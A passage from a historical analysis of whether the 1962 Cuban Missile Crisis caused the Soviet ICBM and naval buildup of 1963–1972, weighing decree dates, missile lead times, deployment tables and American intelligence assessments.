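The R-36 (SS-9) is the most important missile clearly ordered before the crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *R-36 / SS-9 SCARP* and RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-36 rocket family* date the government's approval to 16 April 1962, while Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K67 missile* dates it to 12 May. Either way, the order came at least five months before Kennedy saw the photographs from Cuba. That spring the government also approved Chelomey's UR-500, an even larger rocket that he first planned as a weapon but that was eventually used to launch spacecraft.

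The R-36 was a heavy missile, with a warhead of up to 20 megatons by Russian accounts, and its designers meant it to get through American missile defences. The missile caught fire on the pad at the first launch attempt, in September 1963, and seven of the first ten launches failed. Yangel's team needed 85 launches and more than two and a half years to finish testing. The first regiment went on alert at Uzhur, in Siberia, on 5 November 1966.

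Kahan and Long wrote that Khrushchev "pressed ahead" with the R-36 after the crisis, and Missilery.info describes its development as accelerated. Neither cites an order to hurry, and the lead time gives little support to the idea that the work was sped up. The R-36 took about four and a half years to go from decree to first regiment, compared with two and a half for the R-16, though the comparison is rough because the R-36 was a more demanding design. The crisis may have put extra pressure on Yangel, but it did not get the missile into service quickly.

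### Chelomey and Yangel compete for the light missile

None of these missiles was well suited to a force of a thousand. The R-36 weighed 184 tonnes and needed a shaft more than 40 metres deep. The United States was meanwhile installing Minuteman, a small missile suited to mass production. The first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis.

That winter Chelomey and Yangel were competing to build a Soviet equivalent. Chelomey offered the UR-100 (SS-11) and Yangel the R-37. *UR-100*, an article on the Russian military history site Military Review, says that Khrushchev settled the matter by promising, in the heat of the moment, to let both bureaus go ahead. On 23 March 1963 a draft decree was submitted with a covering letter, whose signatories included Malinovsky, the commanders of the missile forces and of air defence, the chief of the General Staff, and the heads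 of the aviation, electronics and nuclear industries. A week later the Presidium adopted the draft almost unchanged as decree 389-140, which gave Chelomey the order.

Yangel wrote repeatedly to the Central Committee and to Khrushchev, asking him to keep his promise. After Khrushchev fell from power, Brezhnev did not feel bound by the promise. So Soviet leaders had chosen between rival missiles twice within two years of the crisis and funded only one each time, Chelomey's light missile in 1963 and Yangel's heavy missile in 1964.

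Chelomey promoted the UR-100 partly by arguing that it could also be used on submarines and to intercept incoming American warheads. The interceptor role may help explain why the air defence commander signed the letter. The government dropped both ideas in 1964.

The decree of 30 March 1963 came five months after the crisis, which makes the UR-100 the best candidate for a missile that the crisis produced. However, some evidence that Chelomey was already designing it before October 1962 weakens the case. RussianSpaceWeb lists the UR-100 by name in the family that he proposed to Khrushchev at the start of the decade, and its page *UR-100 ballistic missile family* dates the interceptor version to 1962–63. Two bureaus also had light missiles ready to show Khrushchev within a few months of the crisis, whereas the preliminary design of the UR-200 was finished sixteen months after its first decree.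 The two bureaus had probably done some of the work before the crisis.

Soviet engineers had also been studying American missiles. The collection that Bystrova reviewed includes a report on how Soviet ICBMs should develop, dated 13 March 1962, in which Yuri Mozzhorin, the director of a leading rocket institute, compared them in detail with American ones. Missilery.info describes the UR-100 as a response to Minuteman, and Soviet planners already had good reason to want such a response before the Cuban crisis.

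The name UR-100 in the original proposal does not show that the later missile had already been designed. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the numbers in the UR series came from each rocket's expected weight at liftoff. If the number meant tonnes, the proposed UR-100 would have been more than twice as heavy as the 42-tonne missile that Chelomey eventually built, and he may have reused an old name for a new project. Missilery.info's *UR-100 strategic missile system with 8K84 missile* dates development from the decree, and none of these histories gives a dated design for the light version from before the crisis. Most likely, the idea and some preliminary studies predated the crisis, but the government committed money and factories to it only afterwards.

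### Why the UR-100 suited mass deployment

Chelomey's missile and the R-36 both used nitrogen tetroxide and a form of hydrazine, which ignite on contact and can be stored at ordinary temperatures. Both liquids are corrosive, so Chelomey's engineers put membrane valves between the tanks and the engines to keep the propellants out of the engines until launch. His missile could then stand fully fuelled for years, whereas a fuelled R-16 could stand for only days or weeks. Crews no longer had to fuel the missile during a crisis, when an attack might already be on its way.

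The factory delivered each missile in a sealed container filled with inert gas, which kept out damp air until launch. Four connectors carried cables and gas lines through the container wall, so a distant command post could check the missile's condition and prepare it for firing. A loading machine lowered the missile and its container into the ground without a crane. Maintenance teams were meant to visit about once a year. At a test base near Moscow, engineers kept one fuelled missile in an ordinary silo and another at 50 degrees for a year to speed up corrosion. They found no serious faults, and the results helped them extend the guaranteed life of later versions well beyond the original five years.

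The container also allowed a simpler silo. By Military Review's figures, the UR-100's shaft was just under 23 metres deep and 4.2 metres across. The R-36's was 41.5 metres deep and 8.3 metres across, so builders had to dig out about seven times as much earth for each one. UR-100 silos could stand several kilometres apart because they did not need to share a fuel store. Cables connected ten unmanned silos to one command post. FAS's *UR-100 / SS-11 SEGO* notes that Western analysts recognised the arrangement as similar to Minuteman's.

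The distance between silos protected the missiles more than the concrete did. Each silo could withstand a one-megaton explosion 1,300 metres away, which was modest protection, and Western analysts overrated it by a factor of about 25. But the silos were far enough apart that an attacker had to aim at least one warhead at each, whereas a single warhead could destroy three R-16s. The command post at first stood in an open-dug pit and was easier to destroy than the missiles it controlled. The bureau later designed one that fitted into its own silo.

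Mass production started early as well. The Khrunichev plant in Moscow was making UR-100s in 1964, before the first test flight, although Military Review notes that this was normal Soviet practice because missiles were needed for the tests. Two aircraft factories, in Omsk and Orenburg, also made them. There were sixty test launches between 19 April 1965 and 27 October 1966. Four weeks later, on 24 November, the first regiments went on alert at four sites from the Volga to eastern Siberia.

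### The count, year by year

The next table uses Norris and Cochran's 1990 figures for launchers at the end of each year. From 1969 the Soviet totals include launchers for the RT-2 (SS-13), first 40 and later 60. This small solid-fuel missile has no separate column.

| End of year | R-7, R-16 and R-9 | R-36 | UR-100 | Soviet total | Added in the year | American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
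| 1962 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 203 |
| 1963 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 597 |
| 1964 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 100 | 907 |
| 1965 | 213 | 12 | 0 | 225 | 45 | 854 |
| 1966 | 213 | 30 | 90 | 333 | 108 | 1,004 |
| 1967 | 213 | 108 | 380 | 701 | 368 | 1,054 |
| 1968 | 213 | 156 | 540 | 909 | 208 | 1,054 |
| 1969 | 209 | 204 | 600 | 1,053 | 144 | 1,054 |
| 1970 | 209 | 252 | 840 | 1,361 | 308 | 1,054 |
| 1971 | 209 | 282 | 960 | 1,511 | 150 | 1,054 |
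| 1972 | 209 | 288 | 990 | 1,547 | 36 | 1,054 |

Some of the table's figures are uncertain. Norris later settled on 42 Soviet ICBMs at the time of the crisis, rather than 30. The table lists twelve R-36 launchers in 1965, a year before any Russian source puts the missile on alert. The largest discrepancy is in 1969, when Missilery.info lists about 860 UR-100s in place and Norris and Cochran give 600. If the Russian figure is right, the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs that year. By the American figures, the Soviet Union was one launcher behind in 1969 and moved ahead in 1970.

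Still, the general pattern is clear, and Kahan and Long found it too, with slightly different numbers. They counted about 200 Soviet ICBMs in late 1964, 340 in 1966 and 730 in 1967. If these are all counts from late in the year, the force grew by 70 a year until 1966 and then by 390 in 1967, more than five times as fast. On Norris and Cochran's figures, the pace rose from about 76 a year to 368. Most of the growth in 1967 came from 290 new UR-100 silos, or a group of ten every 13 days.

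The increase came four to five years after the crisis. In 1965, three years after it, the Soviet Union added only 45 launchers, fewer than in 1963. Of these, 33 were the last of the R-16 launchers and 12 were the first for the R-36, while the UR-100 was still being tested. Soviet leaders accepted a slow year and waited for better missiles, whereas a government panicking about numbers could have kept adding R-16s.

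The American column is a useful warning against reading causes into this kind of table. The United States added 394 ICBMs in 1963, more than the Soviet Union managed in any year, and nobody concludes that Kennedy was reacting to his success in Cuba. He had set the Minuteman expansion going in March 1961, and the missiles arrived when the factories and builders had finished with them. (The small drop in 1965 came when the Air Force retired its older Atlas and Titan I missiles.)

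### Lead times and what follows from them

The five programs compare as follows. Lead time runs from the decree to the first regiments on alert, or to the start of deployment for the R-9.

| Missile | Decree | First flight | First in service | Lead time | Most launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 (SS-7) | May 1959 | February 1961 | November 1961 | 30 months | 186 to 202 |
| R-9 (SS-8) | May 1959 | April 1961 | November 1963 | about 54 months | 23 |
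| UR-200 | March 1961 | November 1963 | never | cancelled 1964 | 0 |
| R-36 (SS-9) | April or May 1962 | September 1963 | November 1966 | about 54 months | 268 to 288 |
| UR-100 (SS-11) | March 1963 | April 1965 | November 1966 | 44 months | 990 |

The missile took three years and eight months, from 30 March 1963 to 24 November 1966. That was quick for a missile that was new in so many ways, and almost a year faster than the R-36, but slower than the R-16, which Yangel's bureau had rushed through before the crisis. The lead times therefore do not show that Soviet engineers worked under greater pressure after Cuba than before it.

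The 225 ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union had at the end of 1965 must have held missiles from programs that began before the crisis. A new missile ordered in the week the crisis ended would have reached its first regiment in the summer of 1966 if it had taken as long as the UR-100 did. The crisis could have affected how many of the older missiles the government deployed, but not the decision to develop them.

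After 1966, deployment dates are much less useful for telling which missiles were ordered before the crisis. The government ordered the R-36 about six months before the crisis and the UR-100 five months after it, but their first regiments went on alert 19 days apart. Outside observers would have seen a single surge four years after the crisis and could easily have attributed all of it to the crisis.

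Most of the growth came from missiles ordered after the crisis. Between the end of 1962 and the end of 1972, the Soviet Union added 1,517 ICBM launchers. The UR-100 accounts for 990 of them, or 65 per cent. The R-36 accounts for 19 per cent, the R-16 and R-9 for 12 per cent, and the RT-2 for the remaining 4 per cent. Without the UR-100, and with everything else unchanged, the Soviet Union would have had about 560 ICBM launchers in 1972 instead of more than 1,500. A force of about 560 fits the several hundred that American analysts in 1961 thought Soviet leaders wanted.

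This is the best evidence in the missile record for the second step of the argument, but it has two weaknesses. If Chelomey had lost in 1963, the government would presumably have built Yangel's R-37 or more of the heavy missiles instead. And even without the crisis, it might well have ordered a light missile that year, because Minuteman was a good enough reason.

The other weakness is that starting a missile program does not determine how many missiles a country will deploy. Kahan and Long thought that Khrushchev refused to pay for mass deployment even after Cuba, and that Brezhnev and Kosygin approved it in early 1965. They admitted that it was hard to establish who had decided what, but their date fits the construction record for the UR-100, which went from none at the end of 1965 to 90 a year later and 380 a year after that. If they were right, the decision that contributed most to the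 buildup came more than two years after the crisis, and was made by leaders who had just removed Khrushchev, who had taken the Soviet Union into the crisis.

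## The Soviet navy: missile submarines and the ocean-going fleet

The Soviet naval buildup consisted of two programs that people often confuse. One produced submarines carrying nuclear missiles aimed at the American mainland, which were strategic forces, like the ICBMs. The other produced surface ships and attack submarines that could operate for months in distant waters. The missile submarines did far more to change the nuclear balance, although people who say that Moscow learned the value of sea power from the Cuban crisis usually mean the ocean-going fleet.

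### The R-27 and its submarine

The Soviet missile submarines of 1962 typically carried three missiles each, with a range of about 650 km. American Polaris submarines, on patrol since 1960, carried 16 each and could fire them while submerged. The first Polaris missile had a range of 2,200 km, and the version introduced in 1962 could reach 2,800 km.

For a time Soviet leaders seem to have given up on matching this. The CIA's *Soviet Naval Strategy and Its Effect on the Development of Naval Forces* (1963) draws on secret articles that senior Soviet naval officers wrote between 1960 and mid-1962 for a restricted edition of the main military journal. One article mentioned a decision, made before May 1961, to no longer require submarines to attack targets deep in enemy territory because ICBMs could now do it.

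Within a year the policy had changed. According to FAS's *R-27 / SS-N-6 SERB*, the SKB-385 design bureau proposed in late 1961 a light missile for use against land targets, the R-27, and the government authorized it on 24 April 1962. That was the same spring it approved the heavy R-36, and six months before the crisis. Missilery.info's *R-27 submarine ballistic missile (4K10, RSM-25)* attributes the decision to a comparison with Polaris, which had shown that the Soviet navy needed a longer-range missile and a submarine that could carry many more missiles.

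To fit more missiles into a submarine, the engineers had to make each one smaller. They put the engine inside the fuel tank, gave the fuel and oxidiser tanks a common wall, and left off the fins. The R-27 was a third shorter than its predecessor, the R-21, but flew 2,400 km instead of 1,400. The weight a submarine carried for each missile, including the launcher and silo, fell by two-thirds.

The submarine was Project 667A, which Western navies called Yankee. Designers started work on it in 1958. Their first version carried eight missiles in rotating launchers, according to Military Review's *Leninist-class nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines*. The launchers caused problems. FAS's *667A YANKEE I* says a completely new design was authorized in 1962, while Military Review's *Stanovoy ridge NSNF* and Navypedia say the detailed design was approved in 1964. The shipyard at Severodvinsk,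 on the White Sea, began building the first boat in November 1964. It joined the Northern Fleet in November 1967, and the government formally accepted the missile on 13 March 1968.

The R-27 therefore had a lead time of almost six years, compared with less than four for the UR-100. The navy did not receive the submarine it needed for underwater tests until December 1965, and the first launch from it came more than a year later. Any order Soviet leaders gave to speed up work after the Cuban crisis had little effect on this missile.

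Once the first boat was ready, the rest followed quickly. The table uses the dates in FAS's list of individual boats and counts 16 missile tubes per boat.

| Year | Yankees entering service | Total in service | Missile tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 1968 | 4 | 6 | 96 |
| 1969 | 6 | 12 | 192 |
| 1970 | 7 | 19 | 304 |
| 1971 | 11 | 30 | 480 |
| 1972 | 4 | 34 | 544 |

In 1967 the United States completed its Polaris force of 41 submarines with 656 missiles. Soviet nuclear-powered missile submarines then carried 104 missiles, according to Huckabey (2018), a doctoral thesis on how the American navy saw its Soviet rival. By 1972 the Yankee-class submarines alone carried more than five times that number, and that year's arms agreement limited both fleets.

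The crisis cannot explain why the Soviet Union began this program, but it may have affected its size. None of these histories gives the date when the designers went from eight missiles per boat to sixteen. If it was after October 1962, the crisis may have influenced the change, though Polaris submarines already carried sixteen and Soviet engineers were trying to catch up with them. Soviet leaders could also have decided after the crisis to build 34 boats instead of, say, 15, and to use a second shipyard, at Komsomolsk in the Far East, which built ten of them.

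There was no sign of a larger program in the summer of 1963. The CIA counted seven new nuclear submarines in 1960, seven in 1961 and eight in 1962. It thought the yards could build at least twice as many, and that production was probably limited by a shortage of reactors and other special components. Its analysts saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was expanding the plants that made these components. They could have missed the early stages of an expansion, but nine months had passed since the crisis, and those plants were an obvious place for a crash program to start.

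### The navy in October 1962

The Soviet navy did not escort the freighters that took the missiles to Cuba. The original plan included a squadron of cruisers and destroyers and seven missile submarines, to be based in Cuba, but in late September Soviet leaders decided not to send them. They sent only four diesel-electric submarines of the type Western navies called Foxtrot, each with a nuclear torpedo among its weapons.

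A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water and has to come up for air to recharge them. The American navy could therefore find a Foxtrot and stay above it until it surfaced. American crews also dropped small practice charges as a signal to surface. Three of the four submarines eventually came up in view of the American navy. Their captains could have sunk American ships, at the risk of starting a nuclear war, but they could not get freighters through the blockade.

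Khrushchev's own policy partly caused this weakness. Between 1955 and 1957 the Soviet government ended ten of its eleven naval shipbuilding programs, and by the CIA's estimate annual spending on new ships fell from the equivalent of $1.9 billion to about $0.8 billion. In January 1960 Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet that surface fleets would soon be obsolete. The naval officers who wrote for the secret journal disagreed and wanted the navy to grow, but even they gave the main attacking role to submarines and kept surface ships for defence.

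In its 1963 study, the CIA found no evidence that Soviet leaders saw a need for forces to protect wartime sea routes to remote places such as Cuba. This was its judgment as of August 1963, by which time the crisis could have shown them such a need. But the secret articles the agency relied on stopped in mid-1962, so the finding is better evidence of Soviet thinking before the crisis than after it.

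Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had commanded the navy since the mid-1950s, wrote about the crisis in the armed forces' newspaper in February 1963. In the translation that Huckabey quotes, he said it had made sailors realise "even more profoundly" the need for vigilance and combat readiness, and he called for more training at sea. He did not ask for a different kind of fleet, and said that a transformation of the navy was already under way. He could hardly have complained in print about Khrushchev's shipbuilding policy, so his silence is weak evidence that he agreed with it. But the navy could increase its time at sea at once, without waiting years for new ships.

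### Gorshkov's fleet in distant waters

The first ships of two new classes, the Kynda missile cruisers and the Kashin destroyers, entered service at the end of 1962, too soon for the crisis to have influenced their design. The *Moskva*, a much larger ship built to hunt submarines with helicopters, followed in December 1967. By then Soviet crews were spending far longer away from home. The navy had kept ships in the Mediterranean continuously since 1964 and made them a separate squadron in 1967, the year of the Six-Day War. Soviet captains there sometimes steered into the middle of American formations.

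American observers disagreed about the squadron's purpose. Many saw it as an attempt to outflank NATO and win influence in the Arab countries. David Cox, an American naval officer whom Huckabey cites, argued in 1969 that the most likely reason was the growing range of Western naval weapons, especially carrier aircraft and Polaris. Geography supports his argument, since a Polaris missile with a range of 2,800 km could reach Moscow from the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships had to be there to have any chance of finding the submarine before it fired.

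The Cuban settlement may have made the Mediterranean more urgent for the Soviet navy. When the United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963, it sent Polaris submarines to the Mediterranean to replace them. The Soviet Union could see and hit the fifteen Jupiters, but it could not find the submarines. The crisis could therefore have contributed to the Soviet Mediterranean squadron even if no one in Moscow felt humiliated. But the United States was building so many Polaris submarines that it would probably have sent some there anyway.

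Soviet attack submarines operated farther from home. In January 1968 one kept up with the nuclear-powered carrier *Enterprise* off Hawaii while the carrier and its escorts tried to outrun it, by some accounts at up to 31 knots. American intelligence had believed that this class of submarine could reach only 25. The encounter alarmed Washington and helped the American navy win money for a faster submarine. However, the Soviet boat belonged to the November class, the first Soviet nuclear attack submarines, which had entered service in the late 1950s, before the missile crisis.

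The R-27's range was so short that the Yankees had to cross the Atlantic or the Pacific and patrol off the coasts of the United States to threaten American cities. This put them close to the strongest anti-submarine forces in the world. The Soviet government authorized a successor, the Delta, in 1965, according to FAS. The Delta's longer-range missiles could reach their targets from waters near the Soviet Union. Until it was ready, a base in the Caribbean would have saved the Yankees a long voyage and let them spend more time on patrol.

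In September 1970 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed building work at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast, where the Soviets had sent a submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines. The Nixon administration told Moscow that a submarine base there would breach the 1962 settlement. In mid-October TASS, the Soviet news agency, published an authorized statement that the Soviet Union was not building a base in Cuba and would continue to observe the settlement. Sonnenfeldt concluded from the statement and from Soviet ship movements that the project was over or ending.

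Sonnenfeldt offered Kissinger two possible reasons why Soviet leaders had tried to set up a base at Cienfuegos. They might have noticed how little Washington objected when their long-range aircraft flew to Cuba, and assumed it would tolerate a base as well. Or they might have wanted to test rumours that Americans were tired and ready to accept parity. Either way, they were bolder than they had been just after the crisis. But they had also planned to base submarines in Cuba in 1962, so Cienfuegos looks more like a return to an old idea than a lesson of the crisis. They also gave way again, in a year when the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs. Having more missiles had not made a base so close to Florida any easier to keep, although Soviet leaders had much less at stake than in 1962.

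### Cuba or Polaris as the cause

In February 1968 Time put Gorshkov on its cover and reported that Khrushchev had ordered him, shortly after the crisis, to "Create a surface fleet." According to Huckabey, this became the accepted explanation for the Soviet navy's growth until researchers traced it to a response to Polaris that Soviet leaders had planned before the crisis. Ullman (1976), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and Soviet Naval Development*, summarised the view many Western analysts then held, that Soviet leaders had seen their policy fail in Cuba because they were weaker at sea, and deliberately set out to build a navy that could support their foreign policy almost anywhere.

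There is some evidence for this. Soviet ships did go to more distant places after 1962, and the navy re-established its marines in 1964 and built landing ships, which are useful for intervening abroad. But Time's story about the order conflicts with what Gorshkov remembered. He recalled hoping, when Brezhnev came to power in October 1964, that a "channel" would open for building large new ships, and he said that Brezhnev told him at their first official meeting that he wanted an ocean-going fleet. If Khrushchev had ordered a surface fleet two years earlier, Gorshkov should not have needed to hope for a change of policy. (He was also flattering the leader who had backed him, so his account needs some caution.)

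The best-known alternative comes from Michael MccGwire, a former British naval intelligence officer who became an academic in Canada. *Out of the Blue* (Ward, 2024) summarises his argument that the Soviet navy grew through a series of defensive reactions, first to carriers whose aircraft could drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union and then to missile submarines. MccGwire dated the decisive shift towards distant waters to about 1961, the year Kennedy enlarged the Polaris program. As the range of American weapons grew, Soviet ships had to go further out to counter them.

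MccGwire worked backwards from the ships to the decisions to build them. Warships are large, few and hard to hide, and a navy cannot change them quickly, so an analyst can use lead times to date the decision behind a new class, as with the missiles. The date is only approximate, and a difference of a year matters a great deal here, because a ship that yards began in 1965 could be the result of a decision in 1961, before the crisis, or one in the winter after it.

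The *Moskva* is the most useful case because its builders laid the keel in December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, so its designers must have been at work long before. Soviet naval officers also proposed anti-submarine ships that carried helicopters in the secret articles of 1960 to 1962. They wanted to find American carriers and submarines far from Soviet shores, and according to the CIA they generally agreed that preventing a nuclear attack from the sea was the navy's most important task at the start of a war. MccGwire's date of 1961 for the decision to send the fleet further out is therefore plausible, and some of the thinking behind it was older. The reversal on missile submarines between May 1961 and April 1962 fits the same period, although those submarines copied Polaris rather than defending against it.

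The dates of ships that appeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s no longer help much in explaining why they were built, but their design does. The Soviet navy classed most of its new large surface ships as anti-submarine ships. This supports Gorshkov's claim in 1967, made partly for propaganda, that the growing threat of attack from the ocean had made a stronger navy necessary. The ships were not very good at anti-submarine work, since Polaris submarines remained almost impossible to find, but the technology was to blame, and their poor performance doesn't mean the navy built them for another purpose.

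If the Soviet navy had set out to undo the failure of October 1962, it would have needed aircraft over the Atlantic, because aircraft from American carriers and airfields would have attacked any ships trying to force a blockade near Florida. Gorshkov publicly defended the decision to do without attack carriers. CIMSEC's *The Evolution of Soviet Views on Fleet Air Defense, Pt. 1* finds almost nothing in Soviet naval writing of the early 1970s about protecting ships from air attack. The new ships carried anti-aircraft missiles, but ten years after the crisis a Soviet convoy bound for Cuba would still have had no fighters of its own.

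## Whether the crisis caused the buildup

The claim that the crisis caused the buildup can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that without the crisis the Soviet Union would have stayed far behind the United States. The weak claim is that it would have caught up anyway, but later, with fewer missiles, or after a harder fight over the money. The Soviet government approved the heavy R-36 missile and the submarine-launched R-27 in spring 1962, months before Kennedy saw the photographs from Cuba, which is a serious problem for the strong claim. The weak claim depends on Soviet spending decisions between 1963 and 1966, which are much harder to trace.

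The timing of the buildup is weak evidence that the crisis caused it, because the two had a common cause. Soviet leaders sent missiles to Cuba largely because the United States was so far ahead in strategic weapons, and they would have had the same reason to build ICBMs without the Cuban deployment. Better evidence would be a change in policy soon after October 1962, such as a decision to spend more on missiles than previously planned.

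### Signs of a decision in February 1963

Within six months of the crisis, American analysts thought they had detected such a decision. In *Signs of Kremlin Decision To Improve Its Strategic Posture*, Thomas Hughes (1963) of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the secretary of state on 4 April that the Presidium had probably agreed in mid-February to spend significantly more on strategic weapons. The bureau's analysts had no Soviet document to go on, so they inferred the decision from public events.

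On 13 February *Pravda*, the party newspaper, still carried the slogan that production should exceed demand, which favoured consumers. On 27 February Khrushchev said in an election speech that "life dictates the necessity of spending enormous sums on maintaining our military might", and admitted that this left less for the people. The analysts concluded that the leadership had met between those dates. The party leaders of Ukraine and Uzbekistan, both Presidium members, had been in Moscow on 16 February, which narrowed the range.

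On 6 March Khrushchev told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that the Soviet Union was committed to a larger strategic force whatever it cost, and that it would not increase its ground forces. A week later, at a special meeting, party and government leaders made Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career running weapons production, head of a new Supreme Economic Council. Weapons agencies would report to the council directly, while agencies that made civilian goods would go through intermediate bodies. The leaders also announced early work on a new plan for 1964 and 1965, which suggested that they meant to revise the existing seven-year plan's targets. At about the same time Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the missile forces, replaced a ground-forces officer as chief of the General Staff.

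Hughes linked all this to what he called the "Cuban fiasco", after which he thought Soviet leaders would not accept an obviously inferior position. But he called the evidence indirect and inconclusive, and said the timing might be a coincidence. He could not say which weapons the leaders had chosen, how many they wanted or when they would get them. Their aim might be superiority, parity, or a way to offset American numbers, such as very large warheads or missile defences. He thought they were probably making a serious attempt at "political parity", meaning a force that looked equal enough to give them more freedom in foreign policy.

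Each sign also has another explanation. Hughes noted that Khrushchev's words to Trevelyan were obviously meant for Washington. Some observers thought the new economic bodies were meant to get more out of scarce resources, and they did not expect a large rise in military spending to follow. Biryuzov's promotion may have had as much to do with politics as with missiles. In *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972*, a master's thesis based mainly on secondary sources, Gorton (1980) places him among the officers who sided with Khrushchev and the party against generals who wanted more independence.

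The American intelligence agencies had drawn a weaker conclusion from the same speech two weeks earlier. In their National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963), they wrote that the speech reaffirmed military priorities at the expense of consumers and might also reflect a decision to spend more than planned. They agreed that Soviet leaders were far from willing to accept inferiority but saw no evidence of an attempt to match American numbers.

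American analysts also expected faster growth than the Soviet Union achieved. They thought it had 80 to 85 ICBM launchers at the end of 1962, about twice the true figure, and would have 250 to 325 by the middle of 1964, an increase of roughly 170 to 240 in eighteen months. By Norris and Cochran's later count, the Soviet Union added 150 in two years. If the crisis did speed up deployment in those two years, deployment still fell short of the rate that American analysts already expected.

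### The struggle over money

A year after Hughes's memorandum, the CIA analyst Irwin Halpern gave a different account of the same winter in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (1964). He agreed that the failure in Cuba had made it politically hard to oppose building more weapons. But he wrote that the expected increase did not follow, and that Soviet leaders instead argued until the spring of 1963 about how to improve their position.

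Halpern thought that most senior officers, backed by Frol Kozlov in the Presidium, wanted more money for the armed forces, bigger machine-building plants and a harder foreign policy. Khrushchev wanted to hold military spending down, shrink the conventional forces while strengthening the missile forces, and use arms talks to slow the Americans. He lost ground in January and February but regained the upper hand by the end of March. By March 1964, in Halpern's judgment, Khrushchev had clearly rejected a radical increase in the production and deployment of strategic weapons.

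Halpern also described his evidence as largely indirect and inconclusive, so both accounts rest on inference. But they are easier to reconcile than they seem. The Presidium ordered the UR-100 on 30 March 1963, as Khrushchev was recovering and five days before the date on Hughes's memorandum. (If Biryuzov had taken up his new post by then, he was among those who had signed the letter asking for it.) The order committed the government to developing the missile but left open how many to deploy. Hughes's analysts had pointed out that new weapons would cost little at first, compared with building more of the old ones. Khrushchev could therefore give the military its missile and put off most of the cost.

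The order also fitted a policy Khrushchev had held for years. In a note to the Presidium, *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, Khrushchev (1959) had proposed cutting the armed forces by 1 million to 1.5 million people because missiles and nuclear weapons could now defend the country. When he told Trevelyan in 1963 that he wanted more missiles and no more soldiers, he was repeating an idea from almost three years before the crisis.

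The crisis probably helped the people who wanted more missiles. In *Khrushchev's Role in the Current Controversy Over Soviet Defense Policy*, another CIA study, Halpern wrote that the crisis had "nurtured the cause" of those who favoured more defence spending. That is a reasonable description of the winter of 1962–63, when they had a stronger argument than before. By the end of March they had the UR-100, but not the large program they wanted.

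### The budget of December 1963

Hughes wrote that the size of any shift towards the military might become clear when the Soviet government published its 1964 budget. On 16 December 1963 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, announced that military spending would fall by 600 million roubles to 13.3 billion. Reuters reported in *Soviet Budget More For Farming, Less For Arms* (1963) that military spending's share of the budget would drop from 16.1 to 14.6 per cent. Khrushchev had also said he was considering reducing the number of troops.

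The cut is weak evidence against Hughes. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that American officials doubted the budget cut's importance, because the published figure did not reliably show what the Soviet Union spent on defence. The government could lower the official number and pay for missiles under another heading. Khrushchev had also raised the possibility of a troop cut, but five weeks later the CIA (1964) found that he had carried out only the budget cut, and saw signs that the military was resisting the rest.

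Still, Khrushchev had good economic reasons to save money. The CIA estimated that Soviet economic growth had slowed from about 6.5 per cent a year in the 1950s to about 4 per cent, and that farm output had fallen by about 4 per cent in 1962. The 1963 harvest was a disaster. Washington experts interviewed in John Heffernan's Reuters article *Farm Shortages May Affect Arms Plan* (1963) expected the Soviet government to move considerable resources from the military to food production. That December, Khrushchev announced a huge program of investment in chemicals, much of it for fertiliser.

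The CIA also estimated that Soviet defence and space spending was about 40 per cent higher in 1963 than in 1958, when it began to rise again after two years of decline. The increase averaged 7 per cent a year. A single figure for five years cannot show whether spending jumped after the crisis, but the rise began more than four years before the crisis.

Deployment sped up in 1964, but Khrushchev kept refusing the massive program that many of his colleagues wanted. Kahan and Long thought he had in mind a gradual buildup that would eventually reach parity or better, and that he meant to use friendlier relations with Washington to gain time for it.

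### Khrushchev's fall and the decision of 1965

The Presidium removed Khrushchev on 14 October 1964, almost exactly two years after the crisis began. Kahan and Long list his reluctance to spend more on the military, his postponement of large-scale missile construction and his failure in Cuba among the main reasons for his removal. If they are right, the crisis may have helped the buildup indirectly by weakening Khrushchev, who was holding it back.

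This is plausible, but the crisis was only one of many complaints. Khrushchev's colleagues also blamed him for the harvest, for reorganising the party in ways that threatened officials' jobs, and for his habit of deciding things alone. They prepared two indictments. The milder one, which they read to the party's Central Committee, hardly mentioned foreign policy. Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the Presidium, drafted the harsher one in case Khrushchev refused to go. In it he attacked Khrushchev's gambles abroad, and complained that over Berlin Khrushchev had tried to frighten the Americans, failed, and had to retreat, which damaged the country's prestige. Polyansky was objecting to bluffing, which the Soviet Union could avoid either by having the missiles or by no longer making threats.

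Even if the crisis had nothing to do with Khrushchev's fall, the change of leaders made a large program more likely. Brezhnev had supervised the missile industry and knew its managers well. He also preferred to keep powerful groups satisfied, whereas Khrushchev had been willing to cancel whole classes of weapons. According to Kahan and Long, Brezhnev and Kosygin approved deployment of the R-36, the UR-100 and a Polaris-type submarine together in early 1965.

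The decisions behind the buildup cannot all date from 1965. The yard at Severodvinsk began the first Project 667A submarine in November 1964, only weeks after Khrushchev fell, so someone had approved it before 1965. Khrushchev had also chosen the R-36 over its competitor in September 1964. The main decision left for the new leaders was how many missiles to build.

Gorton also dates the decision to 1965, but puts more weight on the Twenty-Third Party Congress in the spring of 1966, which approved the next five-year plan. Five-year plans allotted factories and materials, so a large missile program would have needed a place in one. Gorton points out that military spending rose sharply afterward. However, he says mass production of the R-36 and UR-100 started after the congress, which is too late. By the end of 1966 the Soviet Union had 90 UR-100 launchers in place, and builders must have started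 on many of those silos before the delegates met. The congress more likely ratified a program already under way.

Historians have had to infer the reasons for the buildup from the silos the Soviets built, because Soviet defence papers from after 1963 are much harder to obtain than earlier ones. No published document shows Brezhnev or Kosygin deciding how many missiles to build, or giving Cuba as the reason.

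### Kahan and Long's case for reinforcement

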